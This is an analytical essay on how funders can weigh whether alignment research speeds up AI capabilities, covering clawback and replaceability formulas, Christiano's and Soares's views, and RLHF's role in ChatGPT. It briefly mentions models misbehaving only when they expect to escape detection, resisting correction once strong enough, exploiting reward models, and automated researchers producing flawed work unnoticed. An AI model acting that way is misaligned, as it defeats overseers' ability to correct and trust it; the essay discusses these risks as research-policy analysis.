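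Ren and colleagues considered this answer and found it too weak. In early research on how classifiers cope with blurred or damaged images, the proposed scores controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually switched to scores that didn't. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will raise their scores by any available means, including larger models. Ren and colleagues therefore propose designing benchmarks on which general ability doesn't help. This is a good argument for checking how closely scores on a new benchmark correlate with general ability before paying for it. The argument is weaker for a grant to develop a single method, because the funder can insist on comparing the same model with and without the method.

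A more serious problem is that the test measures only the model in the experiment. An interpretability finding may leave that model's scores unchanged and still lead another team to a better design years later, as Poli and colleagues' account of their own work suggests. For this reason, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, thinks it is very difficult to classify research by its effects. He points out that early physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and that Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life.

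The X-Risk Sheet partly addresses this problem by prompting researchers to imagine later uses. For instance, the sheet for a paper on anomaly detection mentions that the work might improve active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it will learn most from. But that is a guess, and researchers may not foresee the most important uses. Safety benefits are uncertain too, so this is a reason to trust the test less, whether a project passes or fails, rather than to assume the worst. The test also leaves out extra revenue, the movement of trained people and the prestige of the field. A funder usually has to decide before there are results to measure, unless the applicant has run a pilot.

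Some researchers think that safety work will eventually need more capable models, so holding back capabilities also holds back safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that many neglected safety problems didn't need more capable models, and that safety researchers could wait for others to build better models and then use them. Their second point has held up well, since companies have kept building much more capable models without help from safety grants.

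Others would drop the two categories and ask how a project affects each risk. Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI that knows more than its supervisors, could reduce the risk that AI learns the wrong goals from mistaken feedback. It could also make AI more profitable, which could bring misuse or an arms race sooner. A single safety score would not show this conflict. Similarly, the table from *Safetywashing* shows that more capable models were better at avoiding misconceptions but also knew more about weapons. Separate estimates for each risk would be more informative if anyone could make them reliably. The balance test needs only two kinds of measurement, so it is more practical as a first check on a long list of projects.

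### Ngo's two axes

Ngo would keep the terms "alignment research" and "capabilities research" but treat them as opposite ends of a spectrum. He argues that the effects of research are hard to predict and that researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more likely they are to consider most existing work useless or harmful. He adds that most machine-learning research is neither, because it improves performance on some narrow task and will not generalise far.

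Ngo places research on two axes. One runs from average performance to the worst case, meaning rare and serious misbehaviour that may occur only when a model expects to escape detection. The other runs from engineering, which tries to make something work, to science, which tries to understand why it works. He calls work near the worst-case, scientific corner alignment research, and work near the opposite corner capabilities research. He narrows the scientific axis to research on what goes on inside a model, because a scientific study of optimisers would mostly help people build better ones. He compares today's focus on behaviour with psychology in the 1950s, when many psychologists refused to study mental states.

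Unlike the balance test, these axes let a funder place a proposal before anyone has run an experiment. But the funder can't tell from a proposal's position how large its capabilities externality would be. Interpretability does well on the scientific axis and might still lead to a better network design. Two proposals at the same position could also differ greatly in their chances of success, and Ngo agreed with a critic that a project's place on the spectrum should take feasibility into account.

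One critic preferred to count work as alignment research if the researcher is mainly trying to make AI aligned. Ngo objected that this would make a paper's category depend on its author's motives. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, may be driven as much by curiosity about neural networks as by concern about AI, and Ngo thinks such curiosity often produces the best science. He also worried that grants would go to people who knew the right things to say. The critic replied that funders should judge whether a proposal looks useful for alignment, whatever the applicant's intentions. Another participant thought Olah's work had little relevance to alignment, so agreeing on the axes would not have settled what to fund.

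In a further reply, a critic who accepted the axes but wanted to add others questioned whether researchers should concentrate on understanding deep learning, since a safer kind of AI might need a different design from the start. The critic also suggested that if only some parts of a theory of agents would immediately help people build agents, researchers should develop the other parts first, but conceded that there may no longer be time to work in that order.

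## Calculating whether a speed-up outweighs the safety gain

The balance test does not specify how much time a gain in capabilities takes away or how much harm that loss does. To compare a speed-up with a safety gain, a funder has to express both in the same unit, such as the probability of catastrophe. The calculation below is a reconstruction that combines arguments several people made separately.

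1. Estimate the gross speed-up, *g*: how many days sooner dangerous AI would arrive because of the project if nobody else ever did the same work.
2. Estimate replaceability, *r*: the share of that speed-up that would have happened anyway. Multiplying *g* by (1 − *r*) gives the counterfactual speed-up.
3. Estimate the clawback, *c*: how many days come back later, as slower progress, for each day lost now.
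4. Estimate *v*, the value of a later day compared with a day now. If a later day is twice as useful for reducing risk, *v* is 2.
5. Estimate *h*, the harm from losing one day at today's value.

The first four estimates give the net cost in days:

net cost = *g*(1 − *r*)(1 − *cv*)

The safety gain, *S*, needs its own discount, *s*, for the share that others would have achieved without the grant. The project does more good than harm if

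*S*(1 − *s*) > *h* × *g*(1 − *r*)(1 − *cv*)

Suppose a grant produces a training method that makes AI progress 2 per cent faster, and dangerous AI is about 1,800 days away. If nobody else ever found the method, the grant would bring dangerous AI about 35 days closer. But another group would have found it 180 days later, so the grant speeds up progress only during those 180 days, which brings dangerous AI 3.6 days closer. Replaceability is therefore about 0.9. With a clawback of 0.25 and later days worth twice as much, half of the 3.6 days is offset, leaving a net loss of 1.8 days. If each lost day adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the grant adds 0.0018 percentage points.

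Suppose also that the method would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 points if nobody else ever found it. If 70 per cent of that benefit would have come anyway, the grant contributes 0.003 points and the funder should pay. If 90 per cent would have come anyway, it contributes 0.001 points and the funder should refuse. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the decision can depend on *s*, which people rarely discuss. A project that passes may still be a poor use of money, because the inequality doesn't account for what else the funder could buy.

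### Replaceability reduces the benefit too

If someone else would have published the same method within months, they would have published the safety improvement too. If *r* and *s* are equal, they cancel out, and replaceability makes the grant's net effect smaller without changing whether it is good or bad.

The two discounts can change the decision only if they differ. Suppose others would have produced 90 per cent of the speed-up but only half of the safety gain. The project then passes as long as its gross harm is less than five times its gross benefit. If the figures are reversed, the gross benefit must be more than five times the gross harm.

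Companies have a commercial incentive to search harder for capabilities than for safety properties that customers won't notice, so the speed-up tends to be more replaceable than the safety gain. A project that produces both may therefore add few capabilities that companies wouldn't soon have found themselves, while improving safety in a way that nobody else was working on.

Timing can have the opposite effect. In the invented example, the 3.6 days stay lost even after the other group catches up. But the safety method only has to exist before dangerous AI arrives, and the other group would have found it more than four years before then, so the grant improves safety only through what researchers build on the method during its 180-day head start. For a method that others are about to find, *s* can easily be higher than *r*.

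Chain-of-thought prompting is the usual example of high replaceability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says that people discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before training the model. He thinks it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick didn't yet work very well.

When several groups use the same technique, some may have copied it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The Chinese developers learn from American models, published techniques, leaked ideas and efficiency gains that others have already tested. A funder who counts such followers as independent discoverers will overestimate *r*,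 because they would have had nothing to copy without the original work.

Replaceability also depends on what other funders decide. If ten foundations each assume that the others will pay for a project, each can conclude that its own money does no harm, even though together they could have stopped the project.

Claims about a project's replaceability should also be consistent with claims about its benefits. One critic of research meant to make AI better at alignment work noticed that its supporters sometimes call it highly tractable because companies have neglected it, but respond to questions about spillover by saying that companies have already found all the easy improvements. If the same skills help with both alignment and capabilities, it is hard to see how both claims can be right.

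### Christiano's guesses about clawback

In 2023, Christiano gave numbers for clawback while arguing that researchers should share what they learn about the abilities of language-model agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, so if they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for performance, there would be a large overhang in agents.

He guessed that for every day of progress gained through better agents, half a day would be recovered later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much for technical safety research as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more, because more people would be working on the risks by then and they could study failures in systems much like the dangerous ones.

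With *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, *cv* is 1 and the net loss is zero. Dangerous AI still arrives half a day sooner, but the recovered half-day is worth as much as the whole day lost. The table shows the net loss from each day of counterfactual speed-up, measured in days at today's value, with negative numbers indicating a gain.

| Clawback | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
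|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

Even if *v* is exactly 2, Christiano's range for *c* therefore allows anything from the full loss to a sizeable gain. He thought *v* was higher for government policy, because governments respond to what AI can already do. A day for policy work in 2023 seemed to him far more valuable than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

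He said he would strongly discourage people from building better agents to improve safety, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements and one more person would change little. This calculation doesn't include his separate view that agents built from readable steps are safer than larger models.

Clawback occurs only if leaving an improvement unmade would have led to rapid progress later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that limits the computing power used for training, and argues that the limit leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Similarly, refusing a grant creates an overhang only if someone else later invests in the idea and can develop it quickly. If the idea takes just as long to develop in 2030 as in 2026, early work on it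 uses up no quick gains, so the clawback is zero.

The mechanism is easier to see for computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that each further tenfold increase lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing a product. In Christiano's example, a company that buys all the available chips can train a bigger model next year, but the next increase has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

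Others put more weight on the time just before AI becomes dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) describes critical windows, levels of capability at which efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. It suggests that pausing AI and restarting it before such a window may not lengthen the window, and may even shorten it. By the same reasoning, a speed-up before the window does less harm than one inside it. But nobody knows when a window will open, so a funder can't be sure whether a grant will shorten the window or only the less important time before it.

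A count of days also leaves out how smoothly AI progresses. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that sudden jumps in capability cause almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If so, an overhang is dangerous even if it doesn't change when dangerous AI arrives, and the formula undervalues work that reduces the overhang.

### Checking the estimates against each other

Christiano pointed out that clawback must average zero over all forms of progress. If every part of AI development moved forward by one day, dangerous AI would arrive exactly one day sooner. So if some kinds of progress have a positive clawback, others must have a negative one, and a day gained now in those others brings dangerous AI more than one day closer. If half of all progress had a clawback of 0.5, the other half would need −0.5, and a day gained there would bring dangerous AI a day and a half closer. At *v*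 = 2, the net loss from that day would be two days.

He expected the clawback to be positive in areas with little investment, because they can grow quickly later, and negative in heavily funded areas. He thought it was probably positive for software and spending specific to machine learning, but well below zero for more and better chips. Funders therefore shouldn't apply his 0.5 to every project, since a new prompting trick may use up an easy gain while a product that finances a chip factory may not.

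Some people argue that momentum makes clawback negative more generally, because early success attracts money and talent that speed up later progress. Christiano disagreed, citing the previous ten years of AI, though he admitted the question wasn't straightforward. The argument for momentum is stronger now that AI helps to build AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason.

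Christiano also complained that the most extreme claims about acceleration add up to far more than all the variation in the pace of AI progress. People say that a new idea, a popular product, a training programme or a burst of publicity each had a large effect. But progress also depends on chips, engineers, investors and customers, and most of these factors can't have had a very large effect at the same time.

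This check works well for small projects, whose effects roughly add up, but less well for large causes that depend on each other. If a product needed both a new training method and a huge investment, removing either one would have prevented the product, so the check would attribute the whole product to each. Someone who says that RLHF brought AI forward by a year should explain how much of that year would remain without the investment.

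### Soares's serial time

Nate Soares uses a simple model to show why serial time matters. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, for instance with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work, however many people join in.

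If AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces of alignment research. A project that brings AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so alignment fails even if the project also completes all 900 years of the other research.

Soares thinks theoretical work may need this time. Researchers sometimes build a field around slightly wrong concepts, and a new generation has to learn them before someone can find better ones. He doubts that alignment could go through this process three times in five years, no matter how many talented people joined once AI looked dangerous. He expects a handful of years, at best, to remain after the first rudimentary general AI appears.

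In this model a year now and a year later are equally useful to the long pieces, so *v* is 1 and any clawback below 1 leaves a net loss. Soares's two years are the change in AI's arrival date after any clawback. If a project sped up AI by two years at first and one year was later clawed back, 25 years would remain, just enough for the long pieces. A funder who compares a project's speed-up before clawback with Soares's two years will therefore overstate the danger.

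The model also conflicts with the assumption that each lost day does the same harm. All the harm comes from the first day lost beyond one year, because AI arrives only about a year after the long pieces of research would be finished. If AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 15 years away, the long pieces would be too late even if no time were lost.

A funder who doesn't know when AI will arrive can go back to treating every lost day as equally harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 20 to 30 years from now. The chance of having the necessary 25 years is 50 per cent, and losing two years cuts it to 30 per cent, so each lost day lowers it by about 0.027 percentage points. In reply to Soares, one commenter guessed that doubling the time between roughly understanding how to build general AI and reaching superintelligence is worth 0.5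 to 1 per cent of the future. If that time would otherwise be five years, the average added day is worth between 0.0003 and 0.0005 per cent, which is 50 to 100 times less than the first estimate. The commenter was valuing a particular period rather than any day before AI arrives, but disagreement about *h* can still easily matter more than disagreement about clawback.

Other commenters questioned the model itself. One asked whether building AI also requires long steps that must be done in sequence. If it does, a project that contributes only to work many people can do in parallel may not bring AI any closer. Soares's argument is strongest if developers can build general AI mainly by scaling up existing methods, while alignment still needs new concepts.

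Another commenter said that engineers can do much of their work in parallel, as rapid technical progress during wars suggests. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. The commenter also thought that researchers may need shared experiments to learn which long questions are worth pursuing, in which case the two kinds of work aren't really separate.

### What would decide between them

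Christiano and Soares mainly disagree about how much people can achieve late in the process. Later days are worth much more than earlier ones if alignment resembles debugging, where thousands of engineers can test models and fix the problems they find. But if alignment is more like developing general relativity, a large late effort won't make up for lost years.

The history of alignment research would be some evidence for Christiano's view if the most useful results came soon after new models appeared, often from people who had just entered the field, and for Soares's if they came from small groups that had spent years on the same concepts. Researchers could also check whether fields that grew tenfold solved their hardest problems sooner, or only published more papers.

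Estimating clawback requires different evidence. If a neglected technique improved rapidly once companies started paying for it, earlier work on it would probably have used up some of those gains. If it improved slowly despite the money, there was little overhang. In either case, a funder would still have to judge whether the time regained was more useful than the time lost, which depends on what people would do with that time.

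### Company spending in 2026

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, or about $2 billion a day. Open Philanthropy's $25 million for tests of AI agents equals about 18 minutes of that spending. If progress depended only on money, a $25 million programme would have to be about 80 times as productive per dollar as these companies to speed up AI progress by one day.

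There is some reason to measure the speed of AI progress by computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, and assumes that better algorithms also require computing power because researchers need it for experiments. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon in the model also grows half as fast. On this model, a grant that buys few chips would barely speed up AI progress. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about algorithms is contestable, since it rules out runaway progress through software alone.

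A grant's cost is a poor measure of how much its findings speed up AI development, because a useful finding can improve the work done on every chip a developer already owns. If computing power for AI grows fourfold each year, a method that lets developers get 1 per cent more out of all of it puts them about 2.6 days ahead, whatever the grant behind it cost. If only one grant in a thousand produces such a method, the average speed-up is less than four minutes per grant.

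The spending comparison is therefore a good answer to the claim that ordinary alignment grants add a lot to the total effort on AI, but it doesn't address the concern that an unusual grant could lead to a widely useful method. A funder should spend its time looking for the few projects that could produce such a method rather than counting a share of the industry's progress against every applicant.

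### Automated research and the value of later time

If AI can do alignment research, a day may produce much more of it later than it does now. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested whether AI can do such research on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. AI systems proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve results on several safety benchmarks at once without losing much general capability. The best methods significantly reduced each problem. They also worked on a benchmark the systems hadn't used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

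Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours and one attempt to design a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones, and giving the AI systems human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. Eight hours and one attempt are not much for a research project, so the comparison doesn't show that AI would beat people who had months.

The experiment supports a high *v* for problems that researchers can already measure, because a developer could run many automated researchers at once. Soares would already expect a large workforce to handle these problems. The experiment doesn't test whether AI can find the concepts that would turn a vague problem into a measurable one. If AI could do that much faster than people, work that takes people 25 years of thought might take less time, and Soares's model would be much less convincing.

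*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that alignment research will be automated safely. Important parts of the research are vague and hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research. Later days of research would then produce more papers, but people would have false confidence in the results.

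Faster research raises the value of clawback less than it seems to because, as Christiano noted, when AI does much of the thinking, later time becomes more valuable but also harder to win back. Suppose AI makes both alignment and capabilities research ten times faster. A later day is then worth ten times as much, but developers need only a tenth of the time to make up for the missing easy improvements. If *v* rises from 2 to 20 while *c* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, *cv* is still 1.

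### The price of a day in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

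If Amodei is right, Christiano's guess in 2023 that later days would be worth more has held up well. But the same judgement makes a speed-up harder to justify now. Some of those more valuable days have arrived, so losing a day in 2026 matters more, and *v* for a new grant may be closer to 1. Clawback also takes time. If critical AI is only a year or two away, making an improvement now that others would have made in five years recovers no time before critical AI arrives. With *c* = 0.1 and *v* = 1.5, each day of counterfactual speed-up loses 0.85 days, compared with zero under Christiano's central guesses.

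The value Amodei puts on time is a judgement, and he has a commercial interest in how a slowdown works. He wants coordination that lets the leading companies keep their advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still opposed a pause, partly because of AI's benefits, and admitted that being ahead speeds up the field. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend preparing for a slowdown but aren't certain that its benefits would outweigh its disadvantages. Someone who expects faster AI to prevent many deaths from disease should subtract that benefit from *h*, which could make *h* negative.

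Others think a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that making the risk very small would take many years. Needing more time doesn't necessarily make each day more valuable. If safety needs ten years and only two are available, losing a day may change little unless people also find a way to gain the other eight.

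In December 2026, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Lifland estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. He thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate comes from a forecasting model rather than from observation, and speeding up a run may not have exactly the opposite effect of delaying one. Even so, a funder shouldn't assume that a method which saves a company six weeks on one model will bring dangerous AI six weeks closer.

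A repeated delay has a much larger effect. Lifland also considered a rule that developers must wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. He estimated that following this rule throughout the period when AI takes over that research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A funder estimating *g* should therefore ask whether a method would speed up one model or every round of AI research that follows.

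## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF began as alignment research and five years later helped produce ChatGPT. It is the best-documented case of a capabilities externality, but people still disagree about how large the externality was, because developers had other ways to make a language model follow instructions.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A newly pretrained language model continues text in the style of the internet, which is often not what a user wants. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

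1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
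3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody rated answers by hand in this step.

Only the difference between two scores matters. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

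1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 per cent chance. When a contractor prefers the lower-scoring answer, training raises its score relative to the other answer's.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that step 1 produced:

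adjusted reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if β is 0.1, an answer that scores 2 but has become 100 times more likely ends up with about 1.54 after the penalty.

Huyen (2023) says pretraining accounted for 98 per cent of the computing power and data that went into InstructGPT. She describes imitation and RLHF as unlocking abilities that the pretrained model already has but that users can't easily reach through prompts. If that is right, RLHF sped up AI progress mainly by making models more useful and profitable.

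### An alignment project at OpenAI

The basic idea is older than OpenAI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and contributed a version that worked with large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward backflips.

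"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gives two motives for this work. Letting people tell an AI system what they really want would address worries about misaligned goals. It would also "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", because reinforcement learning had mostly succeeded on tasks with an obvious score.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF. He has believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well only until it is strong enough to resist correction. He wanted to work on remedies, but most machine-learning researchers he talked to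 weren't interested in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway. He did the work partly to change their minds.

Christiano considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. A prototype with a language model in mid-2017 didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, built a larger team in 2018. The team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). A follow-up made the method look ready for products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead the team that deployed it in them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

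### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT by asking contractors which of two answers they preferred.

| Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | Contractors preferred the small model |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Preferred 85% of the time |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | Preferred 71% of the time |
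| InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3 after imitation only | Preferred 73% of the time |

The contractors were judging how well the models did what people asked, and the small model was better at this than one over 100 times its size, though it didn't have more knowledge. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, which would make alignment a cheap way to improve a product.

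The safety results were mixed. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When prompted to produce toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

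InstructGPT would have done fairly well on the balance test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. It was more truthful than GPT-3, but its scores were lower on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing pretraining text into the last step of training. A funder who checked only those scores would have seen a small alignment tax and no capabilities externality, and would have missed the commercial value of a model that does what people ask.

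OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its business customers in January 2022 and described them as safer, more helpful and more aligned. In November it released ChatGPT, which it says it trained with the same methods, except for slight differences in data collection.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. In it, Christiano argued that researchers need basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. It is hard to convince people that RLHF will fail in some subtle way if nobody has built it and current models still misbehave in obvious ways. Building it also lets researchers test their predictions about how it will fail. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, need some of the same components, especially a reward learned from an expensive human judge. He added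 that an alignment field that avoided all useful engineering would be worse at putting its own ideas into practice.

As for the harm, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more commercially over time, but by then other people would certainly have developed it. He also expected that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, so that faster progress later would cancel most of any time gained.

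Christiano thought it unwise in any case to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called this a wild guess. An effect of that size would put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten.

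He accepted that if training on human evaluations can't work at all for dangerous systems, most of the benefits he claimed aren't real. But he thought the arguments that it can't work were too weak, because most of them apply only to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond.

### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He considered RLHF nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

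He also denied that other people were about to do the same thing. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (he said a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half), he knew of no other capabilities lab that had set up its own RLHF training, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. However, DeepMind released a paper in September 2022 on Sparrow, a chatbot it trained with RLHF. Irving had worked on Sparrow after moving there from OpenAI, so this is weak evidence that an unconnected group would have had the idea.

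Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered because it showed the public how good language models already were. OpenAI had trained it as an assistant for ordinary users and made it easy to try. He thought people would have noticed the progress soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, so it was unreasonable to treat the publicity as having brought in $10 billion that would never otherwise have arrived. He preferred to ask how much money had arrived sooner because of it, and how much sooner.

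Christiano and Habryka differed partly because Christiano had been thinking mostly of investment in OpenAI, while Habryka meant all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. On that basis, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. He estimated that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he guessed that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

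Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money following ChatGPT would go more directly into general AI than most AI investment does, making each dollar three to five times as harmful. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
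|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | Probably accepts 2–5% | $10 billion, or 2–5% |
| How much sooner AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Little, since imitation would have done almost as well | At least half |

Christiano also withdrew part of his complaint that such claims add up to more than all the variation in AI investment. He noted that the variances of independent causes add up, not the sizes of their effects. If yearly investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have moved it by $10 billion. Habryka's figure was therefore not absurd, even though many other events also mattered.

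The estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of about four to eight, which is quite close for guesses of this kind. Those for RLHF are much further apart. Half of Habryka's estimate is four to eight weeks, while RLHF's contribution through ChatGPT could be only a day or two if imitation would have had almost the same effect, as Christiano believed.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, who led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke's report for UC Berkeley. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would obviously have built it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would remove an obstacle to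 selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks lost. He expected regulation to become much harder with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI. Another participant thought that large companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs could make the public more supportive of regulation.

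### What the models of 2022 showed

OpenAI sold two models in 2022 that allow a nearly direct comparison of imitation and RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Both models came from the GPT-3.5 generation, not the original GPT-3, so Habryka was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only change between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

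Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the RLHF model with the older imitation model. When the prompt included four worked examples, the imitation model sorted 250 restaurant and shop reviews slightly more accurately (91.6 per cent, against 87.2). Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30 per cent higher than the imitation model's. The RLHF model could also write poems that rhymed, which the imitation model mostly failed to do. Its summaries were about 65 per cent longer, and it used an average of 42 words when asked for a single sentence. Scale supplied human feedback to OpenAI, so it had an interest in a good result. OpenAI may also have changed more than the training method between the two models.

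This evidence suggests that RLHF modestly improved what the model could do for people who wrote good prompts, and improved it more for people who simply asked, as most chatbot users do. One commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one from there to text-davinci-003. Another had found dialogues with text-davinci-002 unimpressive but thought ChatGPT was far better on the day it came out.

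For most of 2022, many readers of OpenAI's documentation believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accuses the company of deceiving them, though a reply there disputes that it lied outright. This confusion slightly supports Christiano's view, since imitation evidently worked well enough for the RLHF label to seem plausible. But until November, these readers had no RLHF model of the same generation to compare it with.

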